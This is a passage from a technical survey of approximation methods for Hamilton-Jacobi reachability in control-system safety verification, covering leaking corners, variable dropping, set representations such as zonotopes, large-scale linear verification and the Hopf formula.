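At (0.4, 0.4) with two seconds to run, the recombined value is 0.4 and the true value is −0.6. The states that the split analysis wrongly certifies form a triangle between the two axes and the line x + y = τ. For a short horizon, this triangle is a small area at the corner of the safe region. These states are unsafe because the pump must run at u ≥ 0.5 to stop x falling and at u ≤ −0.5 to stop y falling, and it can't do both at once when both tanks are almost empty. As the horizon grows, the triangle eventually covers any given state, and the size of the error has no limit.

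The split analysis is unreliable only when it calls a state safe. An "unsafe" verdict is still correct, because if no control can keep one tank from running dry, no control can keep water in both.

The comparison principle detects the error, but only along the crease x = y. The candidate W = min(x, y) satisfies W ≤ g, and its residual is −0.5 wherever x and y differ. On the crease, a smooth function that touches W from above can have the gradient (½, ½), which gives H = −0.5 and a residual of +0.5, violating the inequality. Randomly sampled states would almost never land on that line, so a sampling test would miss the violation. Subtracting 0.5τ, as the bound of Givens and colleagues permits, makes W sound, but W then rejects some safe states, such as (0.2, 5) over a one-second horizon.

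Avoiding an intersection causes no such trouble because the recombined value is the larger of the two values, and its crease bends the other way. No smooth function can touch that crease from above, so the recombined value cannot fail the test there.

### The same conflict when reaching a goal

Suppose instead that both tanks must hold at least 1 litre at the same moment. From (0.9, 0.9), the pump can raise either tank to 1 litre in 0.2 seconds, so the state passes both subsystem analyses and the recombined set includes it. But the pump can't reach the goal from there, because the tanks must hold 2 litres in total and they hold only 1.8, with the total falling.

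For an intersection of goals, the recombined set can therefore include states from which no control can reach the goal. If the set excludes a state, the goal is unreachable from that state.

### Tubes add a conflict over time

Recombining subsystem tubes can give the wrong answer even when there is no control for the subsystems to disagree about. Suppose both coordinates of a point increase by 1 unit per second, and the target is the square |x| ≤ 0.5, |y| ≤ 0.5. If the point starts at (−1, −3), x is within the target range from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and y from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. The point never enters the square, but its starting state belongs to both subsystem tubes computed over four seconds. Chen and colleagues explain that a tube does not record when a trajectory enters the target, while an intersection requires both subsystems to be in their targets at the same time.

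Whether this error matters depends on the task. If the square is an obstacle, intersecting the tubes marks some safe states as unsafe. If it is a goal, the intersection includes states from which the system can't reach it. For avoidance, marking safe states as unsafe is the only kind of error possible. Suppose every control takes the system from a given state into the obstacle at some moment. Both coordinates are in range at that moment, so every control also takes each subsystem into its own target. The state therefore lies in both subsystem tubes, so their intersection contains the whole true tube.

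The other cases follow from similar arguments. The table assumes no disturbance, and its column for separate controls again assumes that the controls do not affect the shared variables.

| Task | Combining subsystem tubes, shared control | Combining subsystem tubes, separate controls |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid an intersection | Too large, but sound | Too large, but sound |
| Avoid a union | Can be too small, unsound | Exact |
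| Reach a union | Exact | Exact |
| Reach an intersection | Can be too large, unsound | Can be too large, unsound |

Chen and colleagues mark the top row as a case where the full system's tube cannot be recovered, because they ask whether the subsystem tubes determine it. An engineer who needs only a safe answer can still use the intersection. It remains sound with a shared disturbance, because a disturbance that forces the full system into the obstacle also forces each subsystem into its target. In cases that are otherwise exact, a shared disturbance makes the result conservative.

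### Taking the union of single-time sets

For intersections, Chen and colleagues instead recommend recombining the reachable sets separately for each moment, then taking the union over all moments in the horizon. For a goal and no disturbance, this gives the exact tube whenever the individual sets are exact, because it makes no difference whether the control or the arrival time is chosen first. With a disturbance, the union may be too small, because the system may be certain to reach the goal without being able to guarantee any particular arrival time. For a goal, an error in this direction is safe.

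For avoidance, the order matters. A state belongs to a single-time set if every control puts the system in the unsafe set at the same moment. It belongs to the tube if every control puts the system there at some moment, though the moment can differ between controls. The tube therefore contains the union of the single-time sets, and if the union is smaller, using it would classify some unsafe states as safe.

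According to Theorem 3 in the paper's 2016 preprint, the tube equals the union of the single-time sets provided none of those sets in the horizon is empty. A simple example contradicts this. A train can travel at any speed from 1 to 2 kilometres per minute but cannot stop or reverse, and the track is broken between kilometre 5 and kilometre 5.1. Starting from 0, the train must reach the break within five minutes, so its starting state is in the five-minute tube. But that state is in none of the single-time sets. After τ minutes the train can be anywhere from τ to 2τ kilometres along the line, and that whole range never fits inside the break, so the driver can avoid being in the break at any one chosen time.

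With the break as the only unsafe region, the single-time sets are empty for every τ above 0.1, so the theorem does not apply. Suppose we add a second unsafe stretch from kilometre 100 to 101 and make the speed fall smoothly to zero just before it. A train already on that stretch stays there under every control, so it belongs to every single-time set and none is empty. The theorem's condition now holds, but nothing has changed for the train at 0, and the union still excludes it.

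The preprint's proof goes wrong at the step that deals with earlier moments. From a single control that puts the system in the unsafe set at an earlier moment but not at the end of the horizon, the proof infers that the starting state belongs to the single-time set for that earlier moment. But membership requires every control to put the system in the unsafe set at that moment, and the proof shows this for only one. For example, a train at full speed is at the break after 2.5 minutes, but a train at minimum speed has covered only 2.5 kilometres by then. Chen and colleagues published a journal version in 2018, and it is worth checking how that version states the equality before relying on it.

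The preprint tests the theorem on the Dubins car with a square obstacle and a horizon of half a second, and the union matches the tube computed directly in three dimensions. The obstacle is one unit wide, so a car moving at a speed of 1 cannot cross it in that time. With longer horizons or thinner obstacles, the union is more likely to miss unsafe states. Without disturbances, the true tube always lies between the union of the recombined single-time sets and the intersection of the subsystem tubes. An engineer can compute both from the same small grids and treat every state in the intersection as unsafe. The gap between the two sets then limits how much safe space is wrongly marked unsafe.

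### Detecting a possible leak

Leaking corners can occur even when the system is not split, because a task that joins two requirements with "and" creates the same conflict. One control may reach the goal and another may avoid the obstacle, but no single control does both. Lee, Chen and Tomlin (2019) were early to address the problem in *Removing Leaking Corners to Reduce Dimensionality in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, which later work cites for leaking corners in such reach-avoid tasks.

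*Guaranteed Completion of Complex Tasks via Temporal Logic Trees and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Jiang, Arfvidsson et al., 2024) detects possible leaks by tracking the direction of approximation errors. The method breaks a task into a tree of simpler requirements, each with a set of states from which the system can meet it, and labels every set as exact, an over-approximation or an under-approximation. "Not" reverses the direction of the error. "Or" adds no error, but the sets it joins must not have errors in opposite directions. "And" turns exact sets into an over-approximation, and if one of its sets is an under-approximation, the algorithm rejects the tree because the result could have errors in both directions. The method certifies the task only if the set for the whole task is a non-empty under-approximation.

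The toolbox was tested on a simulated car with five state variables that has to park within 30 seconds. Building the tree took 65 seconds, and finding all the steering and acceleration inputs that keep the task achievable then took 18 milliseconds on average. When an obstruction closed one of the two routes through the car park, deleting that branch let the car take the other route without rebuilding the tree. The bookkeeping is quick because it uses only the structure of the task. For the same reason, it flags every "and" as a possible source of error, even one whose requirements never conflict, and correcting any error requires other methods.

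An engineer can sometimes remove the conflict before computing anything. For linear systems, *Overapproximating the Reachable Sets of LTI Systems Through a Similarity Transformation* (Kaynama and Oishi, 2010) changes coordinates so that each subsystem has its own control, then intersects the subsystem sets to get an over-approximation. For the tanks, suitable coordinates are the total p = x + y, which falls at 1 litre per second, and the difference q = x − y, which the pump controls. These coordinates make it clear that failure is inevitable. However, the unsafe set becomes p ≤ |q|, which is neither a union nor an intersection of separate conditions on p and q, so the difficulty now lies in the target set instead of the control.

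If two inputs share one limit, the engineer can also divide the limit between them in advance. A vehicle with a top speed of 1 in any direction can move at up to 0.71 along each axis at once. Giving each subsystem that smaller limit makes the controls independent. The result is sound because the real vehicle can do everything the restricted one can. A scalar control, such as the pump, cannot be divided this way.

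An earlier detection method checked whether the subsystems' sets of admissible controls overlapped at a given state. It worked only for self-contained subsystems with a scalar control. In *Synthesizing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for High-Dimensional Systems Using System Decomposition*, Gong, Jeong and Herbert (2024) use such sets for a related problem, steering a system to a desired state and holding it there.

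### Recomputing only the states that leak

*Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan et al., 2025) keeps the split computation and corrects it where it is wrong. The method relies on the fact that a state can leak only if its two subsystem values are close together.

The tanks show why. Suppose y is lower than x, so the recombined value is y. If the pump runs at u = −1, the best control for the y tank, and x stays at or above y's starting level for the whole period, then this one control achieves the recombined value and the state does not leak. A leak therefore requires the gap between the two values to be smaller than Δ, the amount the x subsystem loses when it runs under the y subsystem's control. Here x drops by 1.5τ, so the condition flags every state where x and y differ by less than 1.5τ.

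The states that leak are those where they differ by less than τ. The condition flags extra states because the pump need not run at full speed. At u = −0.5, y holds steady and x falls more slowly. The theorem by He and colleagues is written as an equality, for value functions that concern a single final moment. For a tube, as the tanks show, the condition can flag states that do not leak, which adds computing time but does not compromise safety.

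The correction works backwards from the target set, one time step at a time:

1. Solve the subsystems on their small grids and combine their values.
2. Flag the states where the subsystem values differ by less than Δ.
3. Recompute the flagged states with the full equation, and copy the combined value everywhere else.
4. Wherever the recomputed value differs from the combined one, recompute the neighbouring states too, and continue outwards until the two values agree.

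Step 4 lets the method succeed even when step 2 misses some of the leaks. It assumes that every connected region of leaking states contains a state where the two subsystem values are equal. He and colleagues do not prove this in general. The search starts from such states, so it could miss a leaking region that has none and leave unsafe states there labeled safe.

The first test is a point moving in a plane with a top speed of 1, whose goal is a square. Each subsystem is computed as if the point could approach at full speed along its own axis, but a point moving diagonally reaches only 0.71 along each axis. The grid has 101 points per dimension. After one time step of 0.02 seconds, 200 grid points had wrong values, and the condition flagged 201. After ten steps, 1,344 were wrong and the condition flagged only 1,001. A necessary condition should not miss any, so the misses probably come from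 the grid solver, whose smoothing spreads errors to neighbouring points. The outward search corrected all the remaining points to within the paper's tolerance of 0.001.

The speedup shrank as the leak spread. For one step, the split computation and the correction together took 2 milliseconds, compared with 33 for the direct solution. For ten steps, they took 165 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the correction, compared with 336 for the direct solution. The correction ran as ordinary Python code on a single processor core, so a better implementation could increase the speedup.

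The other test uses a six-variable model of a drone moving in a vertical plane. As in the tank example, the unsafe set is x ≤ 0 or y ≤ 0, but x and y are now the drone's horizontal and vertical positions. On a grid with 21 points per dimension, or 86 million in all, the recombined value was wrong at 3.9 million points after one step. The correction removed every discrepancy with the directly computed solution. He and colleagues report this numerical comparison only for that one step.

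| Horizon | Split computation | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 2.4 s | 47.1 s | 49.6 s |
| 0.06 s | 6.8 s | 157.4 s | 164.1 s |
| 0.10 s | 11.8 s | 250.8 s | 262.6 s |

The correction takes about 50 seconds per time step, so a one-second horizon would need over 40 minutes. Memory is a greater obstacle. As written, the algorithm visits every state of the full system at each step and stores a corrected value for it. With 21 points per dimension, these values fit easily on a desktop computer, but with 100 points they would need the same 4 terabytes as the unsplit problem. Storing only the leaking states would reduce memory use while they remain few. In the drone test, they made up 4.5 percent of the grid after the first 0.02 seconds.

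## Dropping state variables and treating them as disturbances

Often the exact splits described earlier are unavailable because the only self-contained subsystem that includes a vehicle's position is the whole vehicle. Position depends on velocity, velocity on tilt, and tilt on the rate of tilting, so we can't predict position without all the others. An engineer can still delete a variable from the model and treat it as a disturbance, letting the opponent choose its value at every moment within known limits.

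### Why the error stays on the safe side

In the real system, the dynamics determine the one path that the deleted variable follows. In the reduced model, the disturbance can follow that path or any other within the limits. A control that keeps the reduced system out of danger against all of these paths also does so against the real one. Every state found safe in the reduced model is therefore safe in the real system, and the computed tube is an over-approximation. Similarly, a control that reaches a goal whatever the deleted variable does will also reach it in the real system, so the tube computed for a goal is an under-approximation.

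The *double integrator*, the simplest vehicle model, shows how much this extra freedom can loosen a bound. A cart on a track has a position and a velocity, and its acceleration is at most 1 metre per second squared in either direction. Starting from rest, it can move at most ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 metres in half a second. If we drop the velocity from the state and treat it as a disturbance that can take any value from −1 to 1 metre per second, the bound becomes 0.5 metres. This is four times as large because the disturbance can jump straight to full speed, while the real cart has to accelerate.

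Suppose an opponent sets the acceleration and the cart must not hit a wall. For a cart at rest, the true half-second tube extends 0.125 metres from the wall, and the reduced tube extends 0.5 metres. Now suppose the controller sets the acceleration and must bring the cart within 1 metre of a mark after half a second. A cart at rest can succeed from up to 1.125 metres away, but the reduced analysis guarantees success only from up to 0.5 metres.

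The limits must hold for the whole horizon. The cart can exceed 1 metre per second after the first second, so after three seconds it may have travelled 4.5 metres. The reduced model allows only 3, so it is unsound over that horizon. Narrower limits, where we can justify them, give a tighter bound. After t seconds the cart's speed is at most t metres per second, and if the opponent has to respect that limit at each moment, the half-second bound returns to exactly 0.125 metres. Much of the research on dropping variables is about finding limits of this kind.

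### What a set loses when it is projected

Describing a set by its projections loses detail even before we consider the system's dynamics. If we project a disc of radius 1 onto the two axes and rebuild it from those projections, we get a square of side 2, whose area is 1.27 times as large. A three-dimensional ball becomes a cube with 1.9 times the volume. In ten dimensions, the box has a volume of 1,024 and the ball only 2.55, so the box is about 400 times as large, and its corners are 3.2 radii from the centre. Such volume ratios make the error look worse than it is, since stretching a ten-dimensional set by a factor of 1.82 in every direction also multiplies its volume by almost 400.

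Keeping variables together reduces the loss. If we rebuild the ten-dimensional ball from its projections onto five separate pairs of variables, its volume is 120 times too large. With two groups of five variables, it is only 11 times too large.

The loss also depends on the coordinates. For example, the points in a unit square where x and y differ by at most 0.01 form a thin diagonal strip. The strip's projection onto each axis is the full interval, so the set rebuilt from these projections is the entire square, which has about 50 times the strip's area. In the coordinates x + y and x − y, the strip is almost a rectangle, so rebuilding it from its projections adds very little error.

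### Letting projections limit one another

Mitchell and Tomlin (2002), in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*, keep several low-dimensional projections of an unsafe tube and use each one to limit the opponent's choices in the others. Their method has four steps, and the last three repeat at every time step:

1. Project the target set onto each chosen group of variables.
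2. Back-project the current sets and intersect them. For each point in a group, read off the range of the missing variables from this intersection.
3. Advance each group's set with its own small Hamilton–Jacobi equation, in which the opponent chooses the missing variables from that range.
4. Cut away any part of a set that the other sets rule out.

Mitchell and Tomlin illustrated the method with a ball circling an axis in three dimensions, which they tracked through three two-variable projections. The projection in the plane of rotation stayed a circle, because the missing height does not affect the motion. The other two projections spread from circles into rectangles, and step 4 stopped them from spreading further. When they tilted the rotation by 45 degrees, so that no projection was in the plane of rotation, the over-approximation became much larger.

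The second test was the collision game Air3D without its third variable, the relative heading. In the reduced game, the opponent could choose any heading at any moment. The full computation took about 20 minutes, and the reduced one took less than a minute on a finer grid. To within the grid's resolution, the reduced tube matched the projection of the true tube, so no method that ignores heading could do better. The reduced tube is still much larger than the true tube. Two aircraft flying in the same direction at the same speed are in danger only if they are already too close, but the reduced tube gives them the same wide danger zone as two aircraft flying head-on.

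Mitchell and Tomlin conjecture that the general method is sound. The theorem behind the Hamilton–Jacobi equation assumes fixed limits on the opponent, but the ranges in step 2 change with the state and with time. The aircraft test avoids this difficulty because the heading always ranges over the full circle.

The projections also cannot directly provide an under-approximation. A back-projected set is unbounded in the missing coordinates, so it usually includes states from which the system can't reach the goal.

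### Guaranteeing arrival at a goal

Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, obtain an under-approximation by splitting the state into two groups of variables, x and y, each with its own control. They treat y as a disturbance in the equation for x, and x as a disturbance in the equation for y. They solve the two smaller problems separately, then intersect the back-projected sets. From any state in the intersection, one control brings x to its goal whatever y does, and the other brings y to its goal whatever x does. Because the controls are separate, the system can apply both and reach the joint goal. This holds only if x and y stay throughout within the ranges assumed for them as disturbances.

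The test system is a plane with four state variables, its two position coordinates, heading and speed. Its goal is a square 4 metres wide. One group contains p_x and the heading, and the opponent chooses the speed, between 6 and 12 metres per second. The other contains p_y and the speed, and the opponent can choose any heading. The opponent can therefore push the plane away along the y axis at 6 metres per second or more, so even a plane that starts on the centre line leaves the square within a third of a second.

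The remedy is to divide the range of the deleted variable into pieces and solve one problem for each piece. Suppose the cart's velocity is 0.75 metres per second, and the opponent may choose only velocities between 0.5 and 1. After 0.2 seconds, the cart has moved between 0.1 and 0.2 metres forward, whereas the full range would also allow it to move 0.2 metres backward. But the calculation holds only while the velocity stays in its piece, and it may leave after 0.25 seconds. Thinner pieces give the opponent less freedom but cover less of the real system's motion. For an unsafe target, the analysis must either count leaving a piece as a failure or continue the calculation in the next piece. Otherwise, it could miss a danger in the next piece.

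For the plane, Chen and colleagues split the range of each deleted variable into up to 32 pieces. The best result came from 16 pieces for heading, each 22.5 degrees wide, and two for speed. With more pieces, the computed set shrank again. The best set had only 21.7 percent of the true set's volume, equivalent to shrinking a four-dimensional set to 68 percent of its size in every direction.

At 100 grid points per dimension, the full computation took 12.7 hours and 97 gigabytes of memory. The reduced computation took 50 seconds and 625 megabytes, plus 36 seconds and 6.75 gigabytes to rebuild the four-dimensional set. At 200 points per dimension, the reduced computation took 3.4 minutes, but rebuilding the set took 44 minutes and 120 gigabytes. The paper therefore recommends rebuilding the value function only near the states of interest.

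### Following the dependencies

Li and Chen (2019), in *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition*, return to unsafe targets and give rules for choosing the groups. They use a *state dependency graph*, which has a point for each state variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first one's rate of change depends on the second. The engineer sets the maximum number of variables per group. Each variable in a group must have an arrow to or from another member, and each group must share at least one variable with another group.

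Their running example is a chain of four variables:

dz₁/dt = z₂ + d, dz₂/dt = z₃, dz₃/dt = z₄, dz₄/dt = u

With at most two variables per group, the groups are (z₁, z₂), (z₂, z₃) and (z₃, z₄). The first group lacks z₃, so the opponent chooses it, but only from the values that put (z₂, z₃) inside the second group's current tube. For any other value, the second group's analysis already shows that the state is safe. The algorithm computes all the tubes together, one time step at a time, so that they can keep limiting one another, and then intersects them at the end.

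This works only if the target is an intersection of the groups' targets and has a boundary in each group. If every pair (z₂, z₃) were unsafe, for example, the second group's tube would contain every pair and place no limit on z₃.

For a one-second horizon, the four-variable computation took 420 seconds and the reduced one took 2.5 seconds. In the plotted slices, the reduced tube is slightly larger than the true tube, except in a few places where it fails to contain the true tube. Li and Chen attribute these exceptions to numerical errors and do not report the difference in volume.

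They also applied the method to a six-variable bicycle model of a car, using six overlapping groups of two or three variables. The computation took 17 minutes for a two-second horizon. There was no full solution for comparison, so nobody knows how loose the tube is. In two plotted examples, a car that started outside the tube avoided the unsafe set and one that started inside entered it, but two examples are weak evidence about a six-dimensional set.

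The paper's proof of soundness has a gap. It compares the equations as if the opponent could choose any value of the missing variables, but the algorithm allows only values in the computed range. The required inequality does not follow for values outside that range. A better argument would follow the path by which the opponent forces a failure. This path stays inside the true tube, so the missing variables should stay within the computed ranges. Mitchell and Tomlin sketched a similar argument for their own method but still called the result a conjecture. An engineer who needs a proof can use fixed ranges and accept a larger tube.

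### Choosing what to keep

A reduced model has to keep the variables that define the target and at least some that the control can influence. In the cart example, deleting the velocity also removes the control, because acceleration affects position only through velocity. The best variables to drop have narrow ranges or little effect on the variables that remain.

Keeping one more variable in a group can add little computation time. In *Computation of an Over-Approximation of the Backward Reachable Set*, Stipanović, Hwang and Tomlin described the two-aircraft game with four variables, two for relative position and two for relative velocity, and approximated the unsafe set with flat-sided shapes. The computation took 0.2 seconds with two separate pairs of variables and 0.31 seconds with a single group of three, which gave a visibly tighter set. An exact computation had taken about 15 minutes,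 though on a different computer.

When the dynamics are linear, an engineer can also choose new coordinates that weaken the link between groups. Kaynama and Oishi (2010), in *Complexity Reduction Through a Schur-Based Decomposition for Reachability Analysis*, bound how far the neglected link can enlarge a group's reachable set over a horizon τ:

extra growth ≤ c ξ (e^(aτ) − 1) / a

Here c is the strength of the link, ξ is the largest size of the variables on the other side of it, and a measures how strongly the group's variables affect one another. If a is 1 per second, the bound is 1.7cξ after one second and 147cξ after five, so a weak link matters much more over a long horizon. On a four-variable model of a Boeing 747, the decomposition cut the computing time from 28,547 seconds to 55. It took 94 seconds on an eight-variable model of a distillation column, which was too large to solve in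 full.

Changing units can make c look small without improving anything. If we measure a coordinate in units ten times as large, the link appears ten times weaker, but the target also becomes ten times narrower. In their companion paper on similarity transformations, Kaynama and Oishi warn that strong rescaling can distort the target too much for the computation to be useful in practice.

Variables with little effect on performance may have a large effect on safety. Asadi and Sharma (2026), in *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control*, studied a controller that repeatedly plans six steps ahead for a simulated system with 160 state variables. They ranked combinations of these variables by their effect on performance, and a single combination was enough by that measure. A controller that used only that combination, with no safety check, repeatedly crossed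 the safety limit.

Their own controller adds combinations until it can certify the plan. For each candidate model, it bounds the gap between the reduced prediction and the full system, and it accepts the smallest model for which the plan stays safe despite that gap. The number of combinations rose to 32 near the safety limit and then fell. Adding a combination sometimes increased the error bound before further ones reduced it, so each candidate needs its own check. If every candidate fails, the controller continues with the last certified plan. The guarantee assumes no outside disturbances and a correct full model.

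### When the answer is sound but useless

An analysis that calls every state unsafe is always sound. Givens and colleagues call this the degenerate solution and designed their neural-network method to prevent it. Dropping variables can gradually lead to the same result. Suppose a cart is at rest near a wall and the controller sets its acceleration. The cart is safe at any distance because the controller can keep it still. If velocity is dropped and treated as a disturbance, the danger zone grows by 1 metre for every second of the horizon, so a ten-second analysis marks every cart within 10 metres of the wall as unsafe.

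An unsafe tube is probably too loose if it reaches the edge of the grid, covers states in which the system normally operates without trouble, or keeps growing at a steady rate as the horizon lengthens. In Mitchell and Tomlin's aircraft game, both the true tube and the reduced one stopped growing after about 2.6 time units. A set computed for reaching a goal is probably too conservative if it is empty.

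An engineer can also simulate the full system from states just inside the tube's boundary, using a good controller and the strongest disturbances available. If the system nearly always stays safe, the tube is probably too large, though simulations alone don't justify shrinking it. A more reliable test is to restore one deleted variable and recompute the tube. If both tubes are sound, any state outside either one is safe, so the engineer can keep their intersection. A large reduction shows that the first tube was loose, but a small one doesn't show that it was tight, because another missing variable may cause most of the error.

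## Enclosing reachable sets with simple shapes and simpler dynamics

Most of the methods above still store a value function on a grid, even if a small one. An engineer can avoid grids by describing a set of states with a shape that takes few numbers to specify, such as a box, and calculating how that shape moves. Shape-based methods usually work forwards, starting from the system's possible initial states and enclosing everything it could reach from them.

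The engineer has to choose a controller first and include it in the dynamics, so that only the disturbance remains uncertain. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, no disturbance within its limits can cause a failure. If the enclosure at the final time lies entirely inside a goal, every path reaches that goal. Unlike a backward over-approximation, a forward one is therefore sound for proving both that the system avoids danger and that it reaches the goal.

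### Moving a set forward one step

In a linear system, each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables plus the effect of the inputs. A matrix A holds the weights. Over a time step δ, the matrix Φ = e^(Aδ) moves every state to where it would go without a disturbance. The reachable sets then follow the rule

X(k+1) = ΦX(k) ⊕ V

V contains everything the disturbance can add during one step. The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. For example, [0, 1] ⊕ [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.1, 1.1].

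Applying this rule directly to the initial set covers only the times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, so it could miss a system that enters and leaves the unsafe region between two of them. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018) starts from a larger set so that every later set covers a full time step. This larger set is the smallest convex set containing the initial states and the states one step later, enlarged by a margin that shrinks roughly with the square of the step size.

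### Four ways to describe a set

A *box* gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. It takes little memory to store, but when the dynamics rotate or shear a box, the result is usually no longer a box, so each step has to enclose the result in a new one.

A *zonotope* is a centre c plus a sum of line segments, called generators:

{ c + α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m, with every α between −1 and 1 }

A square is a zonotope with two generators, and a third, diagonal generator turns it into a hexagon. A program applies Φ by multiplying the centre and each generator by it. It adds two zonotopes by adding their centres and joining their lists of generators. Both operations are exact. However, zonotopes are always symmetric about their centre, so they can't represent a triangle exactly.

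The *support function* of a set X gives the furthest extent of the set in any direction ℓ:

ρ(ℓ) = max over x in X of ℓ·x

A set's support function, if known in every direction, describes any closed, bounded convex set exactly. Evaluating it in finitely many directions gives a flat-sided shape that encloses the set. The number of directions needed for a close fit grows quickly with dimension. According to Bogomolov and colleagues, a relative error of ε requires on the order of 1/√ε directions in the plane but 1/ε^(n−1) in n dimensions. However, one direction is enough to check a single unsafe condition such as "the temperature exceeds 50 degrees".

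A *Taylor model* writes each variable as a polynomial in the initial values plus a small interval that contains the remaining error, so it can represent curved sets. For example, if x starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and y = x², the possible states form part of a parabola. A Taylor model represents this curve exactly, while the other three shapes also include the area between its arms. The main computational burden is the number of polynomial terms. At degree four, each variable needs up to 210 terms if there are six initial values and 10,626 if there are twenty.

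| Shape | Represents exactly | Work for one linear step with n variables | Where over-approximation enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Separate limits on each variable | n² | At every step that rotates or shears the set |
| Zonotope with m generators | Linear images and sums of zonotopes | mn² | When a program merges generators or covers the time between steps |
| Support function in m directions | The set's extent in those directions | mn², times the cost of one evaluation | Between the chosen directions |
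| Taylor model with N terms per variable | Polynomial images of the initial set | Nn² | In the interval that holds the error |

General polyhedra would fit reachable sets more closely than simpler shapes do, but adding two polyhedra described by their faces can take on the order of 2ⁿ operations. Neural network verifiers use several of the simpler shapes to pass bounds from layer to layer.

### The wrapping effect

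Suppose the dynamics turn an upright square by 45 degrees at every step without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides √2 times as long. If the program keeps only that box and turns it at the next step, the sides grow by a factor of √2 again. After eight steps the true set has made a full turn back to the original square, but the box has sides (√2)⁸ = 16 times as long and 256 times the area. Engineers call this accumulation of error the *wrapping effect*.

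A zonotope avoids it because the program rotates the square's two generators by 45 degrees at each step, so after eight steps they are back where they started.

Smaller steps make the final box looser. A 1-degree turn lengthens the sides by only 1.7 percent, but a full turn takes 360 such steps and leaves the sides about 480 times too long.

Another cure is never to reuse an enclosure. The state after k steps depends on the initial set through Φᵏ, so a program can apply Φᵏ to the original square and draw a new box around the result. The box is then at most √2 times too wide, however many steps have passed. Bogomolov and colleagues use this form, which also keeps a running total of the disturbance's effects:

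X(k) = ΦᵏX(0) ⊕ W(k), with W(k+1) = W(k) ⊕ ΦᵏV

Disturbances make zonotopes take more computation, because every step adds the generators of V to the list. Programs limit the *order*, the number of generators per state variable, by replacing the less important generators with a box, which brings back some wrapping.

### How far linear systems scale

Computers can multiply matrices with tens of thousands of rows, but operations on sets become impractical at a few hundred dimensions, so Bogomolov and colleagues keep the matrices whole and split only the sets. They describe the initial set by its projections onto pairs of variables. To find where one pair can be after k steps, they multiply each initial projection by the matching 2×2 block of Φᵏ and add the results. Unlike methods that drop variables, this method keeps every influence between variables. It loses only the correlations between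 pairs in the initial set and in the disturbance, and the proven error bound grows with the widths of those sets.

On a 270-variable model of part of the International Space Station, the new method bounded every variable in 160 seconds on a laptop, while the established tool SpaceEx took more than two hours. The bound compared at the last time step was 14.5 percent looser than SpaceEx's. On the other models that both tools could handle, the new method's bounds ranged from 30 percent tighter to 82 percent looser. SpaceEx failed on the models with 578 variables or more. The new method took under seven minutes to prove that a circuit with 10,913 variables stays within a safety limit in continuous time.

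That limit involved only two of the circuit's variables. The method failed to prove limits on weighted sums of many variables, including one for the space station, because the overestimates from each pair of variables add up.

Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, make further use of the same kind of structure. For a million variables, the full matrix e^(At) would fill 8 terabytes. But if the initial states vary in only i independent ways and the unsafe condition involves o quantities, a matrix with o rows and i columns is enough. The program computes this matrix with min(i, o) simulations. It checked the circuit in 3.8 seconds.

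The paper's largest example is a block of material with one heated corner, modelled as a mesh of a billion points. The paper gives the running time as both 13 hours and about 30 hours. The aim was to find how warm the centre could get, and the only uncertainty was the corner's starting temperature, between 0.9 and 1.1. Because the system is linear, the centre's temperature is proportional to the corner's starting temperature, so one simulation is enough to cover the whole range. The set being enclosed is a line segment, and the problem would be far harder if each of the billion variables had its own independent uncertainty. The fine mesh was still needed, because a mesh of a thousand points gave a peak temperature more than three times too high.

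Bak and colleagues check safety only at discrete time steps and use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so a "safe" verdict does not prove safety between those steps or account for rounding errors. They bound the error of each simulation after running it because the standard bound available in advance was too loose to be useful. For a mesh of a million points, it allowed an error of 10 to the power of 16 million.

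The yearly ARCH competition compares verification tools on shared problems. Two tools entered the linear dynamics category in 2026 (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). CORA solved the heated block with 125,000 variables in continuous time in 1,193 seconds. JuliaReach solved that size only in discrete time, in 3,180 seconds. Neither solved the version with a million variables, which Bak and colleagues had solved in 7.4 seconds in discrete time over a horizon half as long.

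Competitors usually tune their tools to known problems, so randomly generated problems are a better guide to ordinary use. The organisers generated these on the test server and placed the unsafe sets close to the reachable set so that a loose enclosure would fail. CORA handled a system with 5,000 variables and five uncertain inputs in 27 seconds, less than the 37 seconds it took for one with 100 variables. JuliaReach used a simple loop that halved the time step after each inconclusive result, and it solved none of the systems with 500 variables or more.

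### The Hopf formula

Forward enclosures require a fixed controller. The *Hopf formula* instead solves the game between control and disturbance, without a grid. It applies if the dynamics do not depend on the state and the target function g is convex. The value for a single final moment is then

V(τ, x) = max over p of { p·x − g\*(p) + ∫ H(p, s) ds }, with s running from 0 to τ

g\*(p) = max over y of { p·y − g(y) }

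Each p describes a plane with slope p. Subtracting g\*(p) lowers the plane until it just touches g from below, and the integral moves it at rate H as the horizon lengthens. In the airway example, g = r − 5 is itself a plane of slope 1, so only p = 1 counts. Then g\* is 5 and H is −1, which gives V = r − 5 − τ as before.

The motion of a linear system depends on its state, but in coordinates that move with the undisturbed system, only the inputs change the state.

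A program can therefore find the value at any one state by searching over n slopes. Bansal and colleagues note that any optimization algorithm will work, such as one that adjusts one coordinate at a time from several starting points. *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) reports that researchers have solved linear systems with up to 4,096 variables this way. However, as Weekly and Bayen point out, the search gives the value at one state, not the whole surface of the tube. That may be enough for a safety filter, because the best p is the gradient of V at the current state, and the gradient determines the control.

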